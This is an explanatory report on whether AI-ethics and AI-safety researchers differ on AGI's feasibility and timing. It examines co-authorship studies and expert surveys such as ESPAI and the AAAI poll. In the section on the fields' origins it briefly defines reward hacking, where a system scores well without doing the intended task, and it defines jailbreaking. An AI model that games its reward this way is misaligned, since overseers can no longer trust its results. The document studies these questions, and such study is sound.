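# What AI-Ethics and AI-Safety Researchers Believe About Whether and When AGI Will Be Built

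## Who are the two communities, and what are they said to disagree about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build it, how soon it might arrive, what kind of system could achieve it, and whether the term is precise enough to debate. Commentators often describe this as a disagreement between two research communities. AI-ethics researchers study fairness, accountability, transparency and the present social harms of AI. AI-safety researchers study alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend), control, and catastrophic risk from more advanced systems. Commentators usually say that the ethics researchers consider AGI a fantasy while the safety researchers think it is close.

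### Two fields and where they publish

*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) lists the typical topics of AI ethics as bias and its effect on social justice, deepfakes and misinformation, intellectual property, privacy, and AI systems' energy use. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces the field to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies (the social study of how both develop). The field gained momentum once deployed systems began to cause harms that people could document. Its two main conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), both date from 2018.

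AI safety has different origins, which Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, trace to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both treated AGI as a possible threat to humanity's survival, so AGI was part of the field's subject from the start. In 2016, a paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this concern into an engineering agenda. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, list its five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking (a system scores well on its target without doing the intended task), human oversight of systems too complex to check directly, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. They also say that effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct effort where it does the most good, heavily influenced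 the field's priorities.

Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of the work appears as preprints and blog posts, which makes the field hard to sample. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES, 1,775 papers, to represent ethics. For safety, it uses 1,780 papers, gathered by extending an existing collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Only the safety papers include attempts to describe the world after AGI arrives. But an ethics researcher can spend a whole career auditing hiring software without needing a view on AGI, so silence on the subject is poor evidence that someone doubts AGI will be built.

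The labels "ethics" and "safety" are rough. Bristow and colleagues call both misleading, because concern for people in the distant future is itself a position in moral philosophy, and biased policing software is a safety matter for the people it targets. The two communities also share a newer venue, the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Bo and colleagues recruited 93 researchers, mainly from that conference, and sorted them into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative work instead of two camps, because some disciplines fit neither.

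### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller conducted the largest measurement of how separate the fields are. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve venues: four general machine-learning conferences, five venues in natural language processing, FAccT, AIES, and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one. On 225 papers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the keywords identified 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but with false-positive rates of 41% and 56%. They therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge from each title and abstract whether the paper's main topic was safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

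Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by its total keyword matches. By this measure, 2,874 papers were pure safety (a score of 1), 2,959 were pure ethics (a score of 0), and only 609 were mixed (anything in between). They scored authors the same way, using each author's combined papers, and drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

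In that network, 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined two people from the same camp. If people in two camps of similar size chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about half.

However, the 83.1% depends on which camp Roytburg and Miller put mixed authors in when they counted ties, and they do not explain how they chose. By the same scoring, 51% of the authors in the network are mixed, meaning they have published on both sides or have written at least one paper whose keywords cover both. Under the paper's definitions, every tie between the camps involves at least one mixed author, because a purely safety author and a purely ethics author could not share a paper without it counting as both. A shared paper also counts toward the scores of everyone who wrote it, so the scoring itself accounts for some of the similarity between co-authors.

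The study's other main finding is weaker than it sounds. In the abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85% of the bridging connections between the fields to 5% of papers, but the figure in their results section is for authors. There, the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the camps. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random over the same network, the top 5% still lay on 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few very well-connected authors and would appear however one divided the network. The distances between the camps are also weaker evidence of a divide than they seem. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels. That gap is real, but pairs of ethics researchers are even less likely to be connected within five steps, at 15.0%.

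So researchers do tend to collaborate within their own field, though perhaps less than the 83.1% suggests. Co-authorship doesn't show whether the two fields hold different beliefs about AGI, because people write papers with colleagues from their own departments, conferences and funding streams. The safety keywords also include "jailbreaking" (getting a model past its safeguards with a crafted prompt), so someone who studies jailbreaks counts as a safety researcher here regardless of whether or when she expects AGI. Roytburg and Miller interpret the barriers between the fields as more social and institutional than intellectual.

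The papers also contain little open argument. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model, with human checks on 272 papers, to score how far each paper in their collection engaged with the other field's positions or combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 32 papers rejected the other side's framing outright (1.48% of the ethics papers and 0.34% of the safety papers). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that such avoidance can entrench oversimplified stories about both groups, such as the story that ethics researchers are "AI capability deniers".

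### The common picture

The disagreement is easier to see outside the proceedings. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) finds it on social media, at conferences, in preprints and in public wagers between opposing researchers.

Quotations that fit the stereotype are easy to find. On the ethics side, the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, devoted a podcast episode to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within about two years. The episode, *AGI* (Bender and Hanna, 2025), set out to explain why AGI is "not inevitable nor possibly even real". On the safety side, Häggström, a mathematician who places most of his own contributions on that side, wrote in June 2024 that estimates of the time to the critical breakthrough had shrunk from decades to, in many cases, less than ten years. He wanted to drop the phrase "long-term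 risk" for an event that many leading experts think may happen this decade.

Bristow and colleagues set out to debunk the stereotype, but they still think it has some basis. They say one of the root differences is how likely each side thinks out-of-control AI is. Safety researchers generally think that continued development will eventually make it possible to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. Ethics researchers consider the probability of this negligible, "if not impossible, in the foreseeable future". This is a generalisation about the two communities, not a poll result. It also concerns uncontrollable agents rather than AGI in general, and someone could believe in AGI while thinking it would be quite controllable. The phrase "in the foreseeable future" also makes the ethics researchers' view partly about timing, not only about whether such agents are possible.

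Descriptions of the safety side also merge separate beliefs. *Measuring the Machine* reports that in 2022 many safety experts warned of danger from imminent superintelligence as models scale up, which combines a belief about when superintelligence will arrive with a belief about how it will be built.

People outside safety research also believe AGI is near. According to a commentary in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Thinking Data & AI Ethics*, "doomers", who are the most frightened of advanced AI, and "boomers", who are the keenest to build it, agree that AGI is imminent. An ethics researcher who scoffs at AGI may be reacting more to a company's sales pitch than to any safety paper.

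### Four claims that travel together

Much of the confusion comes from using "believes in AGI" for at least four different things.

| Claim | A sentence that asserts it |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | It is possible to build AGI, at some date and by some method. |
| Timeline | There is a 50% chance that AGI will exist by 2035. |
| Method | Current approaches, scaled up, will reach AGI. |
| Concept | The term "AGI" is definite enough for a forecast about it to come out true or false. |

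Other writers draw similar distinctions. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the dispute over whether AGI will transform society into three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible, what time frame a prediction should cover, and what path technology tends to follow. They describe the sceptics as an eclectic group, united only by disbelief that AI will live up to expectations. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts on the method claim, that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, and separately on the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

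In his argument for taking AI risk seriously, Häggström separates feasibility from timing and uses very different evidence for each. His feasibility premise is stronger than the one in the table, since it concerns a machine vastly superior to humans in the abilities relevant to taking over the world. He starts from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence through a crude local search, which it would be strange to find had reached the best possible design. Engineers can imitate evolutionary methods, and they can also use the brain as a template. Anyone who accepts a naturalistic worldview and thinks intelligence is fundamentally information processing is then close to accepting the premise. The main objection he sees is that intelligence is exclusively biological, which he finds extremely speculative. This argument does not establish when such a machine will be built. For that,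 Häggström turns to trends in computing and comparisons between current systems and people, and he calls timing a much more delicate question.

The claims constrain one another, but mostly in one direction. Anyone who denies that AGI is feasible must also deny the method claim and any forecast that AGI will arrive. But a researcher can reject the method claim and every short timeline while accepting feasibility. She might think machines can in principle do whatever brains do, consider language models a dead end, and put the even-odds date for AGI at 2090. Headline writers would still call her an AGI sceptic. Someone can also be confident of the outcome without backing a particular method. Fisher and Severini recount that Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who in 1983 declared a technological "singularity" inevitable, thought the technical route to it was unpredictable and unimportant.

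A forecast for a single year can hide whether someone expects AGI to come late or doubts it will ever come. The chance that AGI exists by any given year cannot exceed the chance that it ever exists. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance of ever being possible therefore cannot give it a 50% chance by any year, while someone who is 95% sure it is possible may have a median of 2090. Both will say that AGI is unlikely by 2035.

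The concept claim differs from the other three in that it is about whether AGI forecasts are meaningful. Hanna and Bender (2025) compare two definitions in *The Myth of AGI*. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI means systems that act largely on their own and do most work of economic value better than people can, while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a threshold of $100 billion in profit. A system could meet the profit threshold but fall well short of the charter's definition, which would make "AGI by 2030" true under one definition and false under the other. Someone who considers the term too loose for a meaningful forecast may still think human-level machines are possible, so she cannot answer accurately if a questionnaire offers only a list of years and "never".

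Hanna and Bender write that the term "lacks a precise meaning" and does not refer to any particular imminent technology. Those are objections to the concept claim and to short timelines, although their essay's title reads like a flat denial that AGI can exist. Bender's line in the podcast comes closer to denying feasibility, though she qualified it with "possibly".

The hypothesis worth testing is therefore that AI-ethics researchers tend to think AGI cannot be built at all, while AI-safety researchers tend to think it can. Evidence would confirm this common picture if it showed that many ethics researchers, but few safety researchers, deny feasibility when asked the same question. The picture would weaken if both groups mostly accepted feasibility and disagreed only about when AGI will be built, or whether today's methods will get there. If ethics researchers mainly reject the concept claim,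 comparing the two groups' forecasts would miss what they disagree with.

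## What do surveys ask when they ask about AGI?

The meaning of a survey forecast such as "AGI by 2047" depends on the wording of the question and on how analysts combine the few numbers each researcher gives. This section uses the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) as its example because its organisers publish the questions, the method and the anonymised answers. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the survey four times since 2016, and the expected dates have shifted between rounds. The results below come from the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

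### Two definitions of human-level AI

ESPAI's two questions about human-level AI avoid the term AGI. Some respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). They are asked to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether automation is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it. They are also asked to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so a researcher who expects a world war to halt research in 2035 is meant to leave the war out of her forecast.

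HLMI is a stricter standard than AGI in the usual sense. A system that matched people at most cognitive tasks would not count as HLMI if it couldn't fix a boiler, or if it cost more than a lawyer to do the same work. Someone could therefore expect AGI in 2035 and HLMI in 2060 without contradiction.

Other respondents forecast the full automation of labour (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL is reached when every occupation is fully automatable. This question has the same exception for jury members and the same instruction to think about feasibility, but it omits the instruction to assume that science continues without disruption.

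Both questions come in two forms, and each respondent is randomly assigned one. The fixed-years form asks for the probability that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For FAOL the last interval is 50 years because of a mistake in an earlier survey.) The fixed-probabilities form asks for the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Although both forms ask for points on the same curve, they produce different dates. Grace and colleagues found that respondents given the fixed-probabilities form put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those given the fixed-years form put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the survey combines them with equal weight.

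Neither form includes a direct question about whether HLMI is possible. When asked for a number of years, some respondents typed "never" or "infinity". In the fixed-years form, a respondent who thinks HLMI is impossible can only enter 0% for all three years, but someone who expects it in the twenty-third century might give the same answers.

### From three answers to one date

Each respondent supplies three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Analysts fit a smooth curve to them that gives her probability for every year, using the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves with two adjustable parameters. They then average the heights of everyone's curves, year by year. If F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on up to F_N(t) are the curves of N respondents, the group's curve is

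F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

and the headline date is the year when F(t) reaches 50%.

In an invented example with three respondents, Ana gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 23. Ben gives the same probabilities for 10, 30 and 70 years. Chloe answers "never", which the analysts record as 100,000,000 years, so her probability curve stays at zero for any date that matters.

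| Years after the survey | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 11% | 0% | 20% |
| 20 | 85% | 31% | 0% | 39% |
| 30 | 96% | 50% | 0% | 49% |
| 40 | 99% | 65% | 0% | 55% |
| 100 | 100% | 98% | 0% | 66% |

The group's headline forecast would be about 32 years, when the average reaches 50%. With only Ana and Ben, it would be about 17 years.

Now suppose Chloe thinks HLMI is possible but very distant, and answers 50, 150 and 350 years. The group's 50% date, the one journalists quote, moves from 32 years to 30. Her forecast for the late twenty-second century therefore has nearly the same effect on that date as denying that machines can ever do this. The difference appears only at higher probabilities. If Chloe answers "never", the average can't rise above 67%, whereas with her late forecast it passes 80% after about 125 years. If Ben and Chloe both answered "never",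 the average would stop at 33% and the group would have no 50% date.

Averaging probabilities at least keeps one extreme answer from dominating the rest, whereas averaging the three people's own 50% dates would give 33 million years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a re-analysis of the 2023 data, shows the same effect in real answers. When respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of FAOL, the mean answer was roughly 784,000 years and the median was 70.

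Adamczewski prefers taking the median of the curves at each year. In the invented group, the median is Ben's curve whatever Chloe writes, so the group reaches 50% after 30 years and 80% after about 54. The choice can matter a lot, though he has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. He is more confident that the gamma curve is a poor tool, because a curve with two parameters usually can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance at 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers gave 99.98%. Still, when he replaced the gamma curves with ones that matched every answer exactly, the group's forecast barely changed.

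### Seventy years between two questions

The 2023 survey produced these forecasts:

| Milestone | Responses | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

The FAOL date is 69 years later than the date for machines doing every task, and the gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. This is hard to make sense of, because occupations consist of tasks, and if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it isn't obvious what occupation would be left.

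The gap between HLMI and FAOL appears in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, so curve-fitting didn't cause it. The median respondent put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away and a 50% chance of FAOL 70 years away. Respondents who were asked for the chance within 20 years gave median answers of 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that people with the same beliefs gave different answers because the wording differed. But the two questions also differ in other ways. FAOL respondents were not told to assume that science would continue undisrupted, so they could allow for wars and other setbacks. They had also just estimated when machines could take over four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named an occupation likely to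 be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult cases may have led them to give later dates.

The paper's preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) offers two more possibilities, drawn from testing the questions on people. Respondents may picture physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Or they may take FAOL to mean that machines have actually replaced workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

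Neither version of the paper reports a test of any of these explanations. Researchers could easily test some of them by giving the undisrupted-science instruction to a random half of FAOL respondents, or by asking the FAOL question before asking about the four jobs.

In Grace and colleagues' ranking of milestones by date, full automation of the AI researcher's job also comes later than HLMI. Even if respondents think of physical labour only when they read about occupations, that can't fully explain the later dates, because AI research is mostly desk work.

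People may also easily mistake the FAOL question for one about adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey's wording rules that out. Language models drafted most of the report and staff checked the facts, so the error is only weak evidence about how AI researchers read the question.

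Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Extending each answer in a straight line gave a median of 19 years to human level, which is closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is modest support at best for the HLMI date, since nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before AI as a whole does.

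Most people who cite the survey do not mention the problem. Adamczewski found that others report the HLMI date far more widely than the FAOL date, although the survey gives them equal prominence. He recommends pooling the answers, which yields a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling makes sense if both questions measure one belief about one event. But if respondents had two different events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast for either of them, so I would not quite call pooling a correction.

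The FAOL answers also split sharply. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. The 50% date for FAOL is therefore more an average of people who are nearly certain in opposite directions than a widely shared guess. The wording of the question can also seriously distort comparisons between ethics researchers and safety researchers, because two groups with identical beliefs could appear decades apart if one answered about tasks and the other about occupations.

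### Who answers the survey

AI Impacts tried to invite everyone who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The list of venues omits the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES, as Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The organisers found email addresses for 20,066 people. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. The organisers had first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another, and they extended the payment to everyone after seeing that it increased responses.

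In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace argues that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% but predicted only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. She also compares ESPAI with *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, and puts its response rate at 4%. The paper reports 7.6%, which is the share of people emailed who started the survey, while 4% is the share who ended up in the final dataset. Both are lower than ESPAI's 15%.

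A response rate doesn't show whether non-respondents hold different views. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents, using public information about their careers. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as invitees in general, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

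Mitchell, who did not respond to her own invitation, guessed that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to have their voices heard. She seems to be right about the junior people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), on a separate 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, also found that respondents had weaker citation records than non-respondents and more often worked in academia. This matters only if junior and senior researchers expect different dates. Grace and colleagues found no significant link between citations and HLMI forecasts, though with only 53 to 63 people in each quarter of the citation range, they could easily have missed a modest one. But respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so the shortage of replies from Asia probably makes the group's date slightly too late.

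Enthusiasts can't account for much of the result. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Even if all of them had given it a 100% chance of arriving by 2047, removing them would lower the group's figure for that year only from 50% to about 46%.

The opposite worry, that people decline because they dislike the topic, is harder to dismiss. In 2024 the organisers gave people a link to explain why they were declining. AI Impacts reports that only twelve replied, two of whom wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One concern was that long-term risks draw attention away from "systemic problems". Twelve replies are too few to show how common this concern is, but many AI-ethics researchers would recognise it as a reason to decline.

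### Can researchers forecast AGI, and should anyone ask them to?

O'Donovan and colleagues object that ESPAI belongs to a series "run by an organisation with a focus on existential risk". Its funding from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund raises a similar suspicion. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of it goes to paying respondents. The organisers' reputation also doesn't seem to affect who takes part. In 2022 she sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about AI, and response rates stayed at 8–9% before reminders. She admits that this was not a careful experiment.

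Many of her other replies defend the survey's findings on extinction risk, not its dates. For example, she shows that people who had barely thought about superhuman machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, but she gives no comparable figure for HLMI. The FAOL result is a better defence of the dates, because an organisation that wanted to make AGI look imminent would have little reason to include a question that produces a date of 2116.

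Grace and colleagues largely accept the complaint that AI researchers aren't trained forecasters. They note that subject experts often forecast badly, that respondents' answers differ too widely for most of them to be close to the truth, and that small changes in wording change the results. *Does the AI survey paper say experts are biased in any direction?*, a forum discussion of an earlier paper from the series, faulted that paper for listing reasons to trust experts' foresight while leaving such doubts out of its key findings. The newer paper gives these doubts their own section.

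Grace and colleagues defend the survey by pointing out that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of the guesses are poor. Averaging works when errors fall on both sides of the truth and cancel out, but it doesn't correct an error that everyone shares. The framing effects look like shared errors, because asking for probabilities instead of years pushes the whole group's dates later. A larger sample would measure that shift more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

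O'Donovan and colleagues question whether surveys should ask for predictions at all. They argue that doing so treats researchers as having privileged access to the future, hides the uncertainty and diversity normal in science, and leaves no room for other ways of framing the subject. They instead asked an open-ended question about what worried respondents most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. This doesn't contradict ESPAI, where the median respondent gave a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, because a person can believe that and still worry more about misinformation.

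Grace answers in the AI Impacts FAQ that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to regulate AI or rush it forward is already acting on some guess about the future, and she would rather it consider the guesses of many informed people than rely on the unspoken guess of whoever is in charge. She agrees that the numbers are rough and that nobody should treat them as exact.

The headline date hides uncertainty more than the survey itself does. Each respondent gives three probabilities, and anyone can download the answers. When Adamczewski pooled the answers for the two milestones, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. He recommends quoting at least two points on the probability curve instead of a single year.

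The charge about framing is harder to answer, because the form gives researchers no way to reject the concept claim. If they write a comment where the form expects a number, their answer is discarded. Of 17,793 answers to the milestone questions, Grace and colleagues discarded 95 because they contained no numeric year and 21 because they contained no numeric probability. Few people objected in that way, but a researcher who finds the survey meaningless is more likely to delete the invitation than to write a comment.

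## How many AI researchers think AGI is impossible?

Most surveys of AI researchers ask when human-level AI will arrive, and hardly any ask whether it is possible. The closest questions are whether AGI will ever happen, whether it is inevitable, and whether today's methods will produce it. Between about a fifth and three quarters of researchers give the sceptical answer, depending on the question. Most of that spread comes from differences between the questions, because a researcher can give the sceptical answer to any of them and still think AGI is possible.

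### Early polls

The first polls about human-level AI were small, and pollsters often conducted them at events for people already interested in the subject. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom list one poll of 21 respondents at a 2009 conference on AGI and another of 35 at the 2011 Winter Intelligence conference. Their own survey, from the early 2010s, drew 170 replies.

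Müller and Bostrom's survey let respondents answer "never" instead of giving a year, but its sample makes the share who did so a poor guide to the views of AI researchers in general. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, notes that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, by which he means authors among the hundred most cited in the field. The largest group, 72 people, came from an AGI conference. This group also had the highest response rate (64%, against 31% of everyone invited) and typically predicted earlier dates than the other respondents. Few people who think AGI is impossible attend conferences about building it, so the survey probably undercounts them.

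"Never" is also ambiguous when the question is about probabilities. A researcher who gives human-level AI an 80% chance of ever being built has to answer "never" when asked for the year by which it is 90% likely.

By 2022 pollsters were reaching more typical researchers, but they still weren't asking whether AGI was feasible. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports a survey of people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The organisers deliberately left AGI undefined, since some respondents would surely have objected to any definition. Of those surveyed, 57% agreed that recent research had brought us significantly closer to AGI. Those who disagreed may have thought that AGI was impossible, or that language models were a detour. The survey also found that 23% agreed that AI could plausibly bring revolutionary change but disagreed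 that AGI should be an important concern for their field.

### Ninety-seven conversations

The researcher Vael Gates came closer to addressing whether AGI is possible in interviews with 97 machine-learning researchers in February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Gates found 92 of them through submissions to two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the other five through recommendations. Thirty-eight were PhD students.

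In Gates's example, the interviewer first describes a very general system, perhaps with the cognitive abilities to replace all current human jobs, including those of chief executives and scientists. The interviewer then describes the progress since 2012 and suggests that more money, talent and computing power might carry it further, or that researchers might hit a limit and need a new paradigm. The interviewer then asks, regardless of the route, "do you think this will ever happen, and if so when?"

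Because the interview question doesn't specify how AGI would be built, it is a much better test of whether researchers think AGI is feasible than a question about language models would be. But it isn't neutral, since interviewees who have just heard a summary of ten years of progress may be readier to say yes.

At some point in the conversation, 73 people (75%) said that such systems would be built, and 30 said that they wouldn't. Nine people said both, so 21 (22%) said only that the systems wouldn't be built. Three said neither.

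Of the nine people who said AGI won't happen but also gave a date for it, four put it more than 200 years away and three put it 50 to 200 years away. For some people, "it won't happen" seems to mean something like "not for centuries". Among those who thought humanity would never develop AGI, the most common reason was that they couldn't see it happening on the basis of current progress. That is a claim about the field in 2022, and it is much weaker than the claim that machines can't in principle do what people do. So the 22% includes some people, perhaps many, who were really objecting to the methods of the day.

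Of the 73 researchers who said yes, 32% mentioned a date within 50 years, 40% one between 50 and 200 years away, and 18% one still later, while 28% gave a very wide range. (Some gave more than one answer.) Most of the 73 therefore expected AGI to come, but not during their own careers.

In Gates's data, two interviewees who gave an answer on timing described their area as long-term AI safety, and both expected AGI within 50 years. Nobody who described their area as near-term safety, which here includes fairness and privacy, gave a date that early. This fits the common view that safety researchers expect AGI sooner than ethics researchers, but two people are too few to represent a field, and the difference is about when AGI will arrive, not whether it is possible.

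The percentages are approximate. One person, who had not conducted the interviews, did most of the categorizing of answers, and nobody checked the results comprehensively. Putting three people in the wrong category would shift the 22% by about three points, so such errors matter less than the ambiguity of "it won't happen".

### "AGI is inevitable"

 

In 2024 O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, reached far more people. They collected 43,325 papers posted to a preprint repository between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and language. The papers had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed a random 99,516 of them without offering payment. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and was only in English. Of the 4,260 people in the final dataset, 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

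*Visions, values, voices* (2025) first reported how far respondents agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable". Just over half (51%) agreed or strongly agreed, 24% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 25% chose neither. Tech Brew (2025) changed the wording, reporting that 51% said AI research "will inevitably lead to" AGI, which it described as a system that performs on a par with people, or better, at most tasks. The survey gave no definition, so respondents answered about whatever "AGI" meant to them. The question also set no date, as Tech Brew noted, so someone who expects AGI in 2300 could agree as readily as someone who expects it in 2030.

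The 24% may include researchers who think AGI is possible, because inevitability is a much stronger claim than possibility. A researcher might think that people could build AGI but that a war, a ban or a loss of funding could stop it for good. Or she might think that AGI is 80% likely, and therefore not inevitable.

Still, the result limits how many people can hold each view. Anyone who thinks AGI is inevitable must also think it is possible, so if respondents answered consistently, at least 51% of them believe it is. Those who firmly believe AGI is impossible should all be among the 24% who disagreed that it is inevitable, along with an unknown number who think it is possible but avoidable.

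The 25% who chose "neither" complicate this a little. Some may have thought the term too vague to agree or disagree with, which would make them sceptics about the concept. Others may dislike making predictions. In its report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) says the field went through several "winters" after promising too much, and learned to avoid speculating about the future. It also says that willingness to speculate has historically been a major source of division between groups of people concerned about AI. A researcher trained in that tradition might choose "neither" for almost any statement about AGI.

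O'Donovan and colleagues also found that respondents who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Believing that AGI is coming is therefore weak evidence that someone belongs to the safety camp.

O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply, and they warn against reading too much into the results. With a 7.6% response rate, a difference of a few points from 51% would mean little. The survey is also more than two years old, and it closed before OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model (a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers).

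### What 76% of AAAI's respondents doubted

The most widely quoted evidence of scepticism comes from the same AAAI report, which a panel of 24 experienced researchers prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025. In an accompanying survey of the AAAI community, 76% of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

Journalists often made this claim about method narrower than it was. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% had doubts about scaling up large language models. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions language models in its headline, although the article correctly refers to existing AI systems. The AAAI report also covers robots that learn by trial and error, planning systems, and solvers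 that search for logically guaranteed answers. A respondent who took the survey's wording literally doubted that scaling up any of these would be enough to produce AGI.

On the other hand, "scaling up" usually refers to neural networks, so many respondents may well have had language models in mind. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Reasoning models were appearing while the panel was working, and respondents could have differed on whether these were a current approach or the new idea that the field needed.

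AAAI also asked whether neural networks alone would be enough for AGI. According to the trade-press article *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (RTInsights, 2025), 84% of respondents thought they would not. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that most respondents favored a large role for symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers represent knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. In the AAAI report, 61.8% of those who answered the questions on reasoning estimated that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. Because they estimated what such reasoning would require, they probably don't consider it impossible. They may have overestimated the importance of symbolic techniques, though, since 79% of them said reasoning was relevant to their research.

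RTInsights points out, as most coverage did not, that the survey doesn't settle whether AGI is feasible. One passage in the report does bear on that question, in a chapter on embodied AI (systems with a physical body, such as robots) led by the computer scientist Alan Mackworth. The chapter argues that having a body is essential for real intelligence in agents that act in the world, which would count against a chatbot ever achieving it. It concedes that nobody can yet build such an agent with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, but finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to machines with human-level performance or beyond.

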